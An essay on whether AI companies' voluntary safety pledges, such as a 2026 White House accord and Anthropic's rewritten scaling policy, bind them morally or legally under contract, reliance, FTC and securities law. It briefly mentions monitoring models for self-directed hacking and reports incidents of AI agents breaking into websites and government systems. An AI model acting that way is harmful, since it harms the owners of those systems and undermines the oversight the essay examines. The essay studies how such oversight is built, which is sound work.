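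Real pledges are often less clear. "I will be in the office on Friday" can be a prediction, a plan or a promise, depending on whether the listener has asked for assurance. "Committed" is ambiguous too, since a restaurant can say it is "committed to excellence" without promising each diner an excellent meal.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others attended the meeting but did not sign,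 including the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft had joined both the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company should:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves;
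2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator make the same check;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work and receiving the reports.

The National Law Review pointed out that the accord has no rules on who counts as independent, no requirement to publish the auditors' reports, and no instructions for a committee that receives bad news. A company could therefore comply with the accord while using an undemanding auditor and keeping the findings private.

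The wording also drew criticism. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, objected to the sentence that introduces the four layers, which says the signatories "believe each company should implement" them. The official wrote that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had failed to comply with them. "Will" would be better, but the official found it only at the end, where the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards.

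This is a fair reading of the sentence about the four layers, which states a belief about what companies should do. Some press reports made that belief sound firmer. Republic World, for instance, wrote that companies "must" monitor their models.

But the signatories returned to the four layers near the end of the document. They wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone required it, though they allowed that it might make sense to turn the layers into law one day. Here "committed" applies to particular actions, unlike the restaurant's commitment to excellence, and the signatories were speaking for their own companies. The natural reading is that they undertook to introduce the controls and audits.

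It is less clear that the companies were trying to assure people of this, as Scanlon's third condition requires. According to Republic World, the accord presents the four layers as the source of the public's confidence in the technology. But a company could think that audits will reassure people once they exist without asking anyone to count on them beforehand. Zuckerberg went further in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), writing that the leaders of the major laboratories "have committed" to the controls and audits, and that this should give people more confidence. News of a commitment can reassure people only if they expect the companies to keep it.

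Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India took this to mean a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure, but pressure is not the same as moral duty. A company can face pressure to do something it has no duty to do, and a promise binds even when nobody would notice if it were broken. Trump could not make the companies' promise for them, but his phrase is evidence of how he understood their signatures, and an executive who thought he had misunderstood could have corrected him.

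### Comparing the clauses

The table compares the accord with one clause from each of the earlier pledges.

| Clause | Key words | Is it a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: publish a report on each significant new model | "commit to" | Yes |
| 2024: do not develop or deploy a model if the risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | "commit not to" | Yes, but each organisation sets its own thresholds |
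| 2026: introduce the four layers | "believe", "should" | No, it states a belief |
| 2026: introduce the four layers, as restated near the end | "committed to doing this" | Probably |
| 2026: meet regularly to set standards | "will" | Probably, and mainly to the other companies |

The 2023 clause comes closest to an everyday promise. The action is specific, outsiders can check it, and the companies used the language of commitment in a document the government had asked for. The commitment's duration is less certain, because the companies stated it only as an intention.

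The 2024 clause has the strongest wording. Its signatories also "undertake" to develop their models in accordance with the commitments, and "undertake" is the word Searle used to explain promising. In another paragraph they in effect promise again, saying they will "adhere to" the commitments. The content of the promise is less clear, because each company sets its own thresholds. A man who promises to stop drinking when he has had too much has made a real promise, but it won't restrain him much if he also decides how much is too much. The Seoul text partly remedies this by saying that it should be "possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. A company whose thresholds were too vague for that would not have done what it undertook to do.

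The accord is firmer than "believe" and "should" suggest, but it requires less than the Seoul clause. Its signatories undertook to look for problems and ensure that someone fixes them, but not to hold back a model if they couldn't fix it. The accord also had no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing by November could have said it still planned to start.

### Deadlines for the accord

The government began to follow up within weeks. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models.

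On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account, which lists SpaceX where the accord listed xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They "committed to" having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Their agreement on board committees was weaker. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date to review compliance.

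Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting a report by the news site Semafor, described the accord as "nonbinding" but said the meeting gave it "heft". Both descriptions can be right. The accord is unenforceable, but a breach is much easier to see when a promise has a date. If the White House reported the agreement accurately, a company with no outside auditor on 1 January 2027 has broken its word unless it has an excuse or has been released from the promise. But a company whose board committee has not met by February can say that it aimed to and failed.

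The dates also give the government a stronger claim to be the promisee, because the companies agreed on them directly with its officials. If the government is the promisee, the task force could extend the dates. A company that hired its auditor in March with the task force's permission would not have broken its promise to the government. The company's customers could still complain if it had also promised them an auditor by the end of December.

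## Contract law, reliance and the power to rewrite a commitment

To enforce an AI company's safety commitment in court, a person would usually have to show that the commitment was part of a contract, or that she had relied on it and lost something as a result. Most safety frameworks also allow the company to change them, which would make either claim harder.

### What turns a statement into a contract

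In English law, a contract has four ingredients:

- an offer, in which one side proposes terms and shows that it will be bound if the other accepts;
- acceptance of those terms;
- consideration, which means that each side gives something in return, such as money, work or a promise;
- an intention to create legal relations.

A man who promises to drive his friend to the airport makes no contract, because the friend gives him nothing in return and neither of them intends the promise to be legally binding. American courts apply much the same tests, but they give less weight to whether the parties intended to be legally bound, unless one of them made it clear that it did not want a contract.

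A company can make an offer to people it has never met. The classic example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1892. The company sold a rubber ball that puffed carbolic acid into the user's nose, and advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using it three times a day for two weeks. Louisa Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the reward.

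The company argued that the advertisement was only a "puff", or sales talk. But the advertisement mentioned £1,000 in a bank account, "shewing our sincerity in the matter", and Lord Justice Lindley asked what that sentence was for if the company didn't mean what it said. The company objected that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that it had made an offer to the whole world, and a contract only with the people who did what the offer asked. Carlill accepted by using the ball and didn't have to write in. Her use of it was also consideration, because it inconvenienced her and because public use of the ball was good for sales.

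A bug bounty, in which an AI company offers a stated sum to anyone who finds a way around its safeguards, works the same way. A safety framework usually doesn't, because it doesn't require its readers to do anything. Carlill had to use the ball for two weeks, but a member of the public can do nothing that would count as accepting Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and gives Anthropic nothing in return for it. Bowen also described the reward as open to anyone who met the condition before the company retracted it. So even if a framework were an offer, the company could withdraw it from everyone who had not yet accepted.

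### Why a published policy usually isn't a contract

Northwest Airlines passengers lost their case over the airline's privacy policy, even though they had bought tickets and so had a stronger argument than most readers of a safety framework would. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NASA asked the airline for three months of passenger data for research on airline security. Northwest handed over names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries without telling the passengers. In its online privacy policy, Northwest Airlines (2001) had told customers that they were "in complete control" of their travel planning, including the use of the information they provided, and that it gave hotels, car rental agencies and other third parties only the information needed to arrange a trip.

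A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' claims in June 2004. *The value of privacy policies* quotes the court's reasons for rejecting the contract claim. Northwest had kept discretion over what information was "relevant" and which third parties needed it. The passengers said they had relied on the policy but never said they had read it, so they had not shown that anyone accepted the supposed offer. Samson's *Court Holds That Airline's Disclosure Of Personal Information Concerning Passengers Is Nonactionable* reports that the court also applied the usual rule that "general statements of policy are not contractual". A federal court in North Dakota reached the same conclusion that September in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), adding that the passengers had identified no loss that contract law would compensate.

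Each of these reasons would weaken a lawsuit over a safety framework. OpenAI's promise to wait until it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk leaves at least as much to the company's discretion as Northwest's policy did. Few customers have read the frameworks, and even one who had would struggle to say how much money she lost when the company loosened its framework, if the model then did no harm.

Courts have disagreed. In *In Re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005), a federal judge in New York assumed that JetBlue's privacy policy was a contract. Goldman's *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?* points out that this directly contradicted the Northwest rulings, because JetBlue's passengers had not alleged that they read the policy either. Their claim still failed because they had no financial loss. A company that wants to avoid this argument can state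 that its policy is not a contract. *Do we have a contract*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that Delta defeated a privacy claim because its policy contained such a disclaimer.

### Who has relied on a safety framework?

American law also protects some people who relied on a promise without giving anything for it. The doctrine is called promissory estoppel, and its best-known statement is in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law. Under section 90, a promise is binding if:

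1. the person who made it should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act, or to refrain from acting;
2. it did so;
3. enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The court may limit the remedy as justice requires.

In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Company* (1959), a company's board resolved to pay Anna Feinberg $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She had worked there for 37 years, but she gave nothing new in return for the pension, so there was no contract. She retired about eighteen months later. When the company cut her payments, a Missouri court made it pay in full because she had given up her job in reliance on the promise.

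The closest parallel to Feinberg's case would be an engineer who turned down a better-paid job because a recruiter assured her that his company would stop training before its models became too dangerous. But Feinberg's employer had promised to pay her for life, whereas safety frameworks generally come with a warning that they will change, so a court might think it unreasonable for the engineer to rely on any particular clause surviving. If she did win, she would probably get some of the pay she had given up. A court seems very unlikely to order the company to stop training a model because one engineer had turned down another job.

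Other companies relied on Anthropic's policy in a looser sense. Explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the original policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. This partly meets the first two conditions, because Anthropic wanted to influence other companies and believes that it did. The third is harder to meet, because a rival that spent money on safeguards got safer models in return and could have rewritten its own framework whenever Anthropic rewrote its policy.

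Governments could claim that they relied on a pledge by delaying regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for capability scaling policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. But a government that delayed a law because of a pledge can still pass it. People who might die in an epidemic that the pledge was meant to prevent are in the weakest position, because most of them did nothing in reliance on it. In England, even an engineer who had relied on the pledge would probably lose, because courts there generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence.

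In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that its contracts with the companies that distribute its models would require them to follow the same or similar safety measures. These contracts would give Anthropic a claim against a careless distributor, but a distributor would have a claim against Anthropic for carelessness only if it had negotiated one.

### Promises that their maker can cancel

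Someone who says "I'll mow your lawn on Saturday if I feel like it" has made what lawyers call an illusory promise. It does not bind the speaker, who can mow the lawn or not without breaking it, and it cannot serve as consideration for anyone else's promise.

A promise can be illusory if the party making it has the power to change its terms, depending on what that power allows. Blockbuster, a video rental company, could change its online terms at any time by posting a new version. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to hold customers to the arbitration clause in those terms, because nothing prevented Blockbuster from rewriting it even for disputes that had already begun.

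The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had a policy of finding other work for managers whose jobs it abolished. It had said it would keep the policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. In 1992, after some months' notice, it ended the policy, and former managers sued. The court held by four votes to three that an employer may end an open-ended policy like this one after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. The majority also held that the promise had not been illusory, since Pacific Bell had to keep it while the policy lasted.

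A safety framework is therefore not illusory merely because the company can amend it, but how much it binds depends on the amendment procedure. In 2023, Anthropic's board of directors had to approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. The company also had to record a change in the document before acting on it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes. The board still approves them in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has the same procedure.

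The amendment procedure prevents an executive from quietly waiving a rule just before a launch. But the trust has no veto over changes, the public may get no notice of them, and the board can amend the procedure itself by following it. Everyone whose agreement the company needs is part of the company or connected with it. The procedure is therefore a real constraint, but if the company follows it to weaken the policy, no outsider could complain of a breach.

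Anthropic's list of revisions (2026) includes two smaller changes. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it put its next level of security into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level had to protect against. Both changes may have been sensible, but when a company amends a requirement it has just missed or will soon have to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just found the requirement inconvenient.

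### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The 2023 policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set out the security and other safeguards required for a set of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had to test a model during training whenever its "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. It also had to test every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning slightly before the model became dangerous enough to need the next level's safeguards.

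Anthropic undertook to pause training if a model set off the warning before the next level's security measures were ready, and to resume only once the measures were in place or the warning proved to be a false alarm. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and predicted that its commitments would be "difficult, binding constraints". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original text as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

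In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the more demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations to the industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

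| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs do |
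| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be strongest. They also don't require one when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it often will be. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it has said explicitly since April 2026. In version 3.4 it adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it could keep that promise by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

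### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The main reason Anthropic gives in version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the post that accompanied the new version, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

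- Tests had proved less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and likely to need help from the national security community.

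The company says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It deserves some credit for not doing so, since a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to detect.

Critics argue that Anthropic made a promise and broke it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely take this view, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

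The 2023 text supports the critics more than the company, because Anthropic had already considered competitors when it wrote the policy. The company foresaw a "substantial loosening" of the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote about measuring risk, it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2025 the policy had a more general exception for cases where competitors were careless, so the company retreated in stages.

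The difficulty of meeting the higher levels is an especially weak reason for dropping the promise. In 2023 the company warned that compliance might require technical breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it couldn't comply. Contract law sometimes excuses a person when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable, but the promise to pause already covered a failure to build adequate safeguards in time.

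Anthropic's policy had always included a power to make changes, and the company used it openly. That is probably a complete defence in contract law, but it is a weaker one morally, because a power to make changes doesn't always extend to the main point of a promise. If a man agrees to look after his sister's dog for the summer and adds that he may have to adjust the arrangements, he can change the dog's mealtimes. But if he takes the dog to a shelter in July, his sister could fairly object, even though he had warned her about adjustments. The promise to pause was the main point of Anthropic's policy, and the company had told readers in 2023 that it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or revising a test.

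### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

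The exception doesn't make OpenAI's promise illusory, because OpenAI can't use it until a rival has released a dangerous system. A promise to repay a loan "unless my house burns down" is still a promise. The clause is also narrower in one respect than Anthropic's change of position, which was based on a forecast. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it forecast, in which a careful company falls behind reckless ones, "has not yet arisen".

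But OpenAI decides whether it has met its conditions, and the condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks. If a dangerous system is already on the market, almost any one new system can seem to add little risk. Two companies reasoning this way could loosen their safeguards in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the other had been at its least careful. OpenAI can also revise the framework, so it could remove the conditions before relying on the exception.

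### Whether announcing a change is enough

A company can usually change a voluntary commitment legally by announcing the change, though some state laws now impose requirements on developers who change their frameworks. If nobody has a contract and nobody can prove reliance, the company owes nobody a duty to keep the commitment. Even under *Asmus*, it could end an open-ended policy by giving reasonable notice.

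Whether an announcement also satisfies a moral duty depends on whether the company made a promise. Scanlon's account of assurance suggests that a timely warning may be enough if the company only led people to rely on it, but that if the company made a promise, it needs either a release from the people it promised or a good justification for breaking it.

Even where a warning could be enough, it helps only people who can still act on it. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A customer could then switch to another supplier, although she might not find one with a firmer commitment. An engineer who had joined two years earlier because of the promise to pause could resign, but she would already have given the company two years of work. Her position would be better if the company had announced the change six months ahead and consulted its staff.

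Anthropic's reason for changing the commitment is therefore a stronger moral defence than the fact that it announced the change. If the company made the promise for the public's benefit, and keeping it would leave the public in more danger, breaking it might be right. This argument is respectable, but Anthropic stands to earn a great deal by not pausing, and nobody independent of the company had to agree with the argument before the change took effect. Anthropic has since made this kind of reasoning somewhat harder to use. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other developers' models are dangerous too, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must explain the comparison.

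An announcement does not release a company from an existing duty not to endanger people, just as warning the neighbours does not make it safe for a driver to speed.

### Commitments with somebody on the other side

Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged that the laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Clothing companies adopted a much stronger kind of voluntary commitment after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

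Brands that voluntarily signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh agreed to independent inspections of their suppliers' factories, to require repairs, and to help make the repairs affordable. If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could take the dispute to a committee with members from both sides, and then to arbitration, where the award could be enforced in court. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million, most of which went toward making factories safer.

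The accord solved two problems that safety frameworks have. A brand couldn't rewrite the agreement by itself, so it had to negotiate with the unions if it wanted easier terms. The unions could also complain on behalf of garment workers, even though most of the workers never read the accord. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no union, so an AI company that wanted to copy the arrangement would have to find a government, an insurer or a public-interest group to represent them.

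Enforceability also deterred some companies. Several large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, declined to sign. Gap objected to the legal liability in particular, and the two companies helped to set up a separate programme. A binding pledge on AI might likewise attract fewer companies than the Seoul commitments did, and the most careless would probably be among those that did not sign.

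OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California because it needed them not to block its reorganisation. In 2025 it was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, under the control of a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose it. Under the commitments OpenAI made in return, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

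Unlike the frameworks, these agreements involve something given in return and an official with the power and the motive to object to a breach. But they deal mostly with who makes decisions and for what reasons. They did not make the Preparedness Framework's thresholds terms of the agreement, and an attorney general could agree to relax the commitments without asking anyone the models might harm.

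### France's promise to stop its nuclear tests

In international law, a public statement can bind a state even without a counterparty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the court held that these statements bound France and that the dispute was therefore over.

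The court thought that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if nobody accepts the declaration or gives anything for it. Other states are entitled to trust the declaration and to insist that the state keep its word. The court said it would interpret such declarations narrowly, because they limit a state's freedom. It refused to read into the French statements an "arbitrary power of reconsideration", so France could not simply change its mind.

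In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, listed considerations that matter when a state wants to withdraw such a declaration, including any terms in the declaration about withdrawing it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The rule applies to states, and no court has extended it to companies, which can make ordinary contracts if they want to be bound. The commission's list is still a good guide to the ethics of changing one's mind, and Anthropic's rewrite meets it only in part. The company had said from the beginning that it would revise the policy, but some people had probably relied on the promise to pause. Circumstances had changed, but competition between developers was not new.

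The French statements contained no procedure for revising them, and the court declined to read one into them. Most safety frameworks do contain one, so the same reasoning is unlikely to apply to them. The White House commitments of 2023 are a closer match, because the companies specified the event that would end them and included no procedure for revising them before then.

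## Laws against misleading consumers and investors

An AI company's safety commitment can create legal liability if what it says about the company's tests is untrue, even if the company was free to say nothing about them. Suppose a café puts up a sign that reads "We test our kitchen for salmonella every week." No customer could force the café to keep testing, but if it stops and leaves the sign up, it is misleading the people who eat there because of the sign.

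### The FTC's test for deception

In the United States, the main federal law of this kind for consumers is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency that enforces it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in a policy statement what it counts as deceptive. Under the test that the FTC (1983) set out, three things have to be true:

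1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would be likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers do about the product, such as whether they buy it.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a company deceived anyone, and courts don't generally require it to prove that the company meant to. Its case is therefore much easier to make than that of the Northwest Airlines passengers, who never said they had read the airline's privacy policy.

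A company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. A few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio can still use the name. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. It may still be liable for a misleading headline even if the small print is accurate.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material and treats safety claims as material too. It generally doesn't act against honest opinions or "puffing", meaning exaggeration that people don't take seriously. Its examples of deception include failure to perform promised services, so a company can deceive people with a promise as well as a description.

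### Google and the advertising industry's code

In 2012 the FTC used a voluntary industry code against Google. The case grew out of an earlier one about Google Buzz, a social network. Google settled it in October 2011 by accepting a consent order, which the FTC could enforce for at least twenty years. Google agreed not to misrepresent how it protected people's privacy, or how far it complied with any privacy or security programme, whether a government or "any other entity" sponsored it.

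Less than a year later, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012) on the FTC's behalf, accusing Google of breaking the order. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that they didn't need to opt out of its tracking cookies because Safari blocked them by default. These cookies are small files that let advertisers follow people around the web. According to the complaint, Google then used hidden code to make Safari behave as if the user had submitted a form, which caused Safari to accept the cookies.

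Two of the three charges were about those assurances. The third was about the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body that regulates its own members. The code required members to post a clear notice of what data they collected and how they used it. Google had stated on its website that it was a member, and had authorised the body to say that it complied with the code. The department argued that Google had misrepresented its compliance because it had not disclosed what it was doing to Safari users.

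The offence was therefore claiming to follow the code, not breaking it. A commentary on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles, explained that the charge also depended on the 2011 order. Without the order, the FTC could still have brought a case under section 5, as it did in the Buzz case, where it accused Google of falsely claiming to follow a transatlantic privacy framework. But it could not have asked for a fine, because it can usually fine a company only for breaking an existing order or rule.

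Google paid $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. This was the largest penalty the FTC had ever obtained for breaching one of its orders, but it equalled less than six hours of Google's 2011 advertising revenue, which was $36.5 billion according to the complaint.

### A developer that skips a test

Suppose an AI developer states in its safety framework that, before releasing any new model, it tests whether the model can help with biological weapons. The test would take three weeks and a rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its model without running the test and leaves the framework on its website.

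How strong the FTC's case is would depend a good deal on the wording.

| What the developer published | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Very little, since it is probably puffery |
| "We intend to test every model before release" | Having no such intention |
| "We test every model before release" | Releasing a model untested and leaving the sentence up |
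| "We tested this model, and it stayed below our threshold" | Not having run the test, or having got a different result |

Real developers make claims of several of these kinds. For example, Anthropic (2026) has a web page about "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". The claim to be "meeting" a commitment is about the present and could be false, while the claim to be "working towards" one is much harder to disprove.

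The FTC would first have to prove that the developer skipped the test. A journalist or customer would see only that a report was missing, but the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony before it sues.

The developer's best defence might be that it wasn't talking to consumers. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) acknowledged that it was dealing only with commercial speech, and a developer could say that it wrote its framework for governments and researchers. But in 1988 the FTC refused to treat an R.J. Reynolds advertisement about research on smoking and heart disease as beyond its reach merely because it read like an editorial. If a developer's sales staff send the framework to hospitals, or its product page links to it, the framework starts to look like part of its marketing.

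Hospitals could count as consumers, since the FTC has protected business customers as well as individuals. The FTC judges a claim from the perspective of its intended audience, so it would expect more knowledge from a hospital's technology department than from a teenager with a free account. Free users also matter commercially. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they go on to recommend Claude at work.

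Materiality is less certain than the FTC's presumptions suggest. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may not care much whether it could also help a terrorist, and the developer could try to show that its customers choose on price and quality. A bank or government department that asks about safety tests before buying would provide much stronger evidence that safety claims matter to customers. The person with the most at stake isn't a consumer of the model, because they might die in an epidemic without ever having used it.

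If the FTC won, the usual result would be an order to stop making the false claim. A 2021 Supreme Court decision removed its main way to recover customers' money through the courts, and the remaining one is slower and mostly covers dishonest or fraudulent conduct. But an order can also impose other duties. Under the Buzz order, Google had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. A developer that misdescribed its tests could likewise be legally required to carry some out, and fined if it didn't.

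The FTC would not have to show that the model had hurt anyone. But it chooses its own cases, and the public cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. Many states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can use. California also separately bans certain false statements by AI developers.

### The 2026 accord and the FTC's inquiry

Some commentators think the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 gave the FTC a way to enforce it by making their commitments in public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeated this argument with approval. In its view, the government could now punish companies that break their word while still letting them choose their own auditors and methods.

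But Cato also worried that vagueness about enforcement would let the executive branch punish companies it disliked. Nobody has said which agency or document would settle whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit, or what sanctions the government could impose. And a new developer that had not signed the accord would have made no claim, so it could not be held to those commitments unless courts came to treat the accord as an industry standard.

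The National Law Review was more sceptical, writing that there is no legal consequence for failing to comply with voluntary commitments. That is true of the accord alone, but there could be consequences if a company also makes false claims about complying. The accord would be an awkward basis for a case because so much of it concerns what companies "should" do. Companies' later announcements could be a much better basis. For example, if a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had seen only half of them, the company would have made a false statement about something that had already happened. If the audit stayed private, the public would have little besides the company's statement to rely on.

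The FTC is already investigating AI developers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the inquiry one day after the signing. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. It could use the responses to compare what the companies told people with what they did.

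Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, and the investigation itself is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got into websites and government systems, so the FTC may never examine the safety frameworks.

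On the same day that the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. These cases could show how specific a safety claim has to be before a court will act on it. However, they concern harm to users, and a claim about biological weapons might be harder to connect to anyone's decision to use a chatbot.

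### What investors have to prove

Investors can sue over false statements themselves, and they can ask for much more money. The general American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to shares in private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it has to show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
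- the investor relied on the statement in buying or selling shares;
- the investor lost money because of it.

For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that investors relied on a company's public statements, because they assume the share price reflects public information. An investor can therefore sue over a safety framework without having read it. Proving a loss is a bigger obstacle. If a developer skips a test and its share price rises because the model came out early, its shareholders have no loss to sue over until the truth comes out and the price falls.

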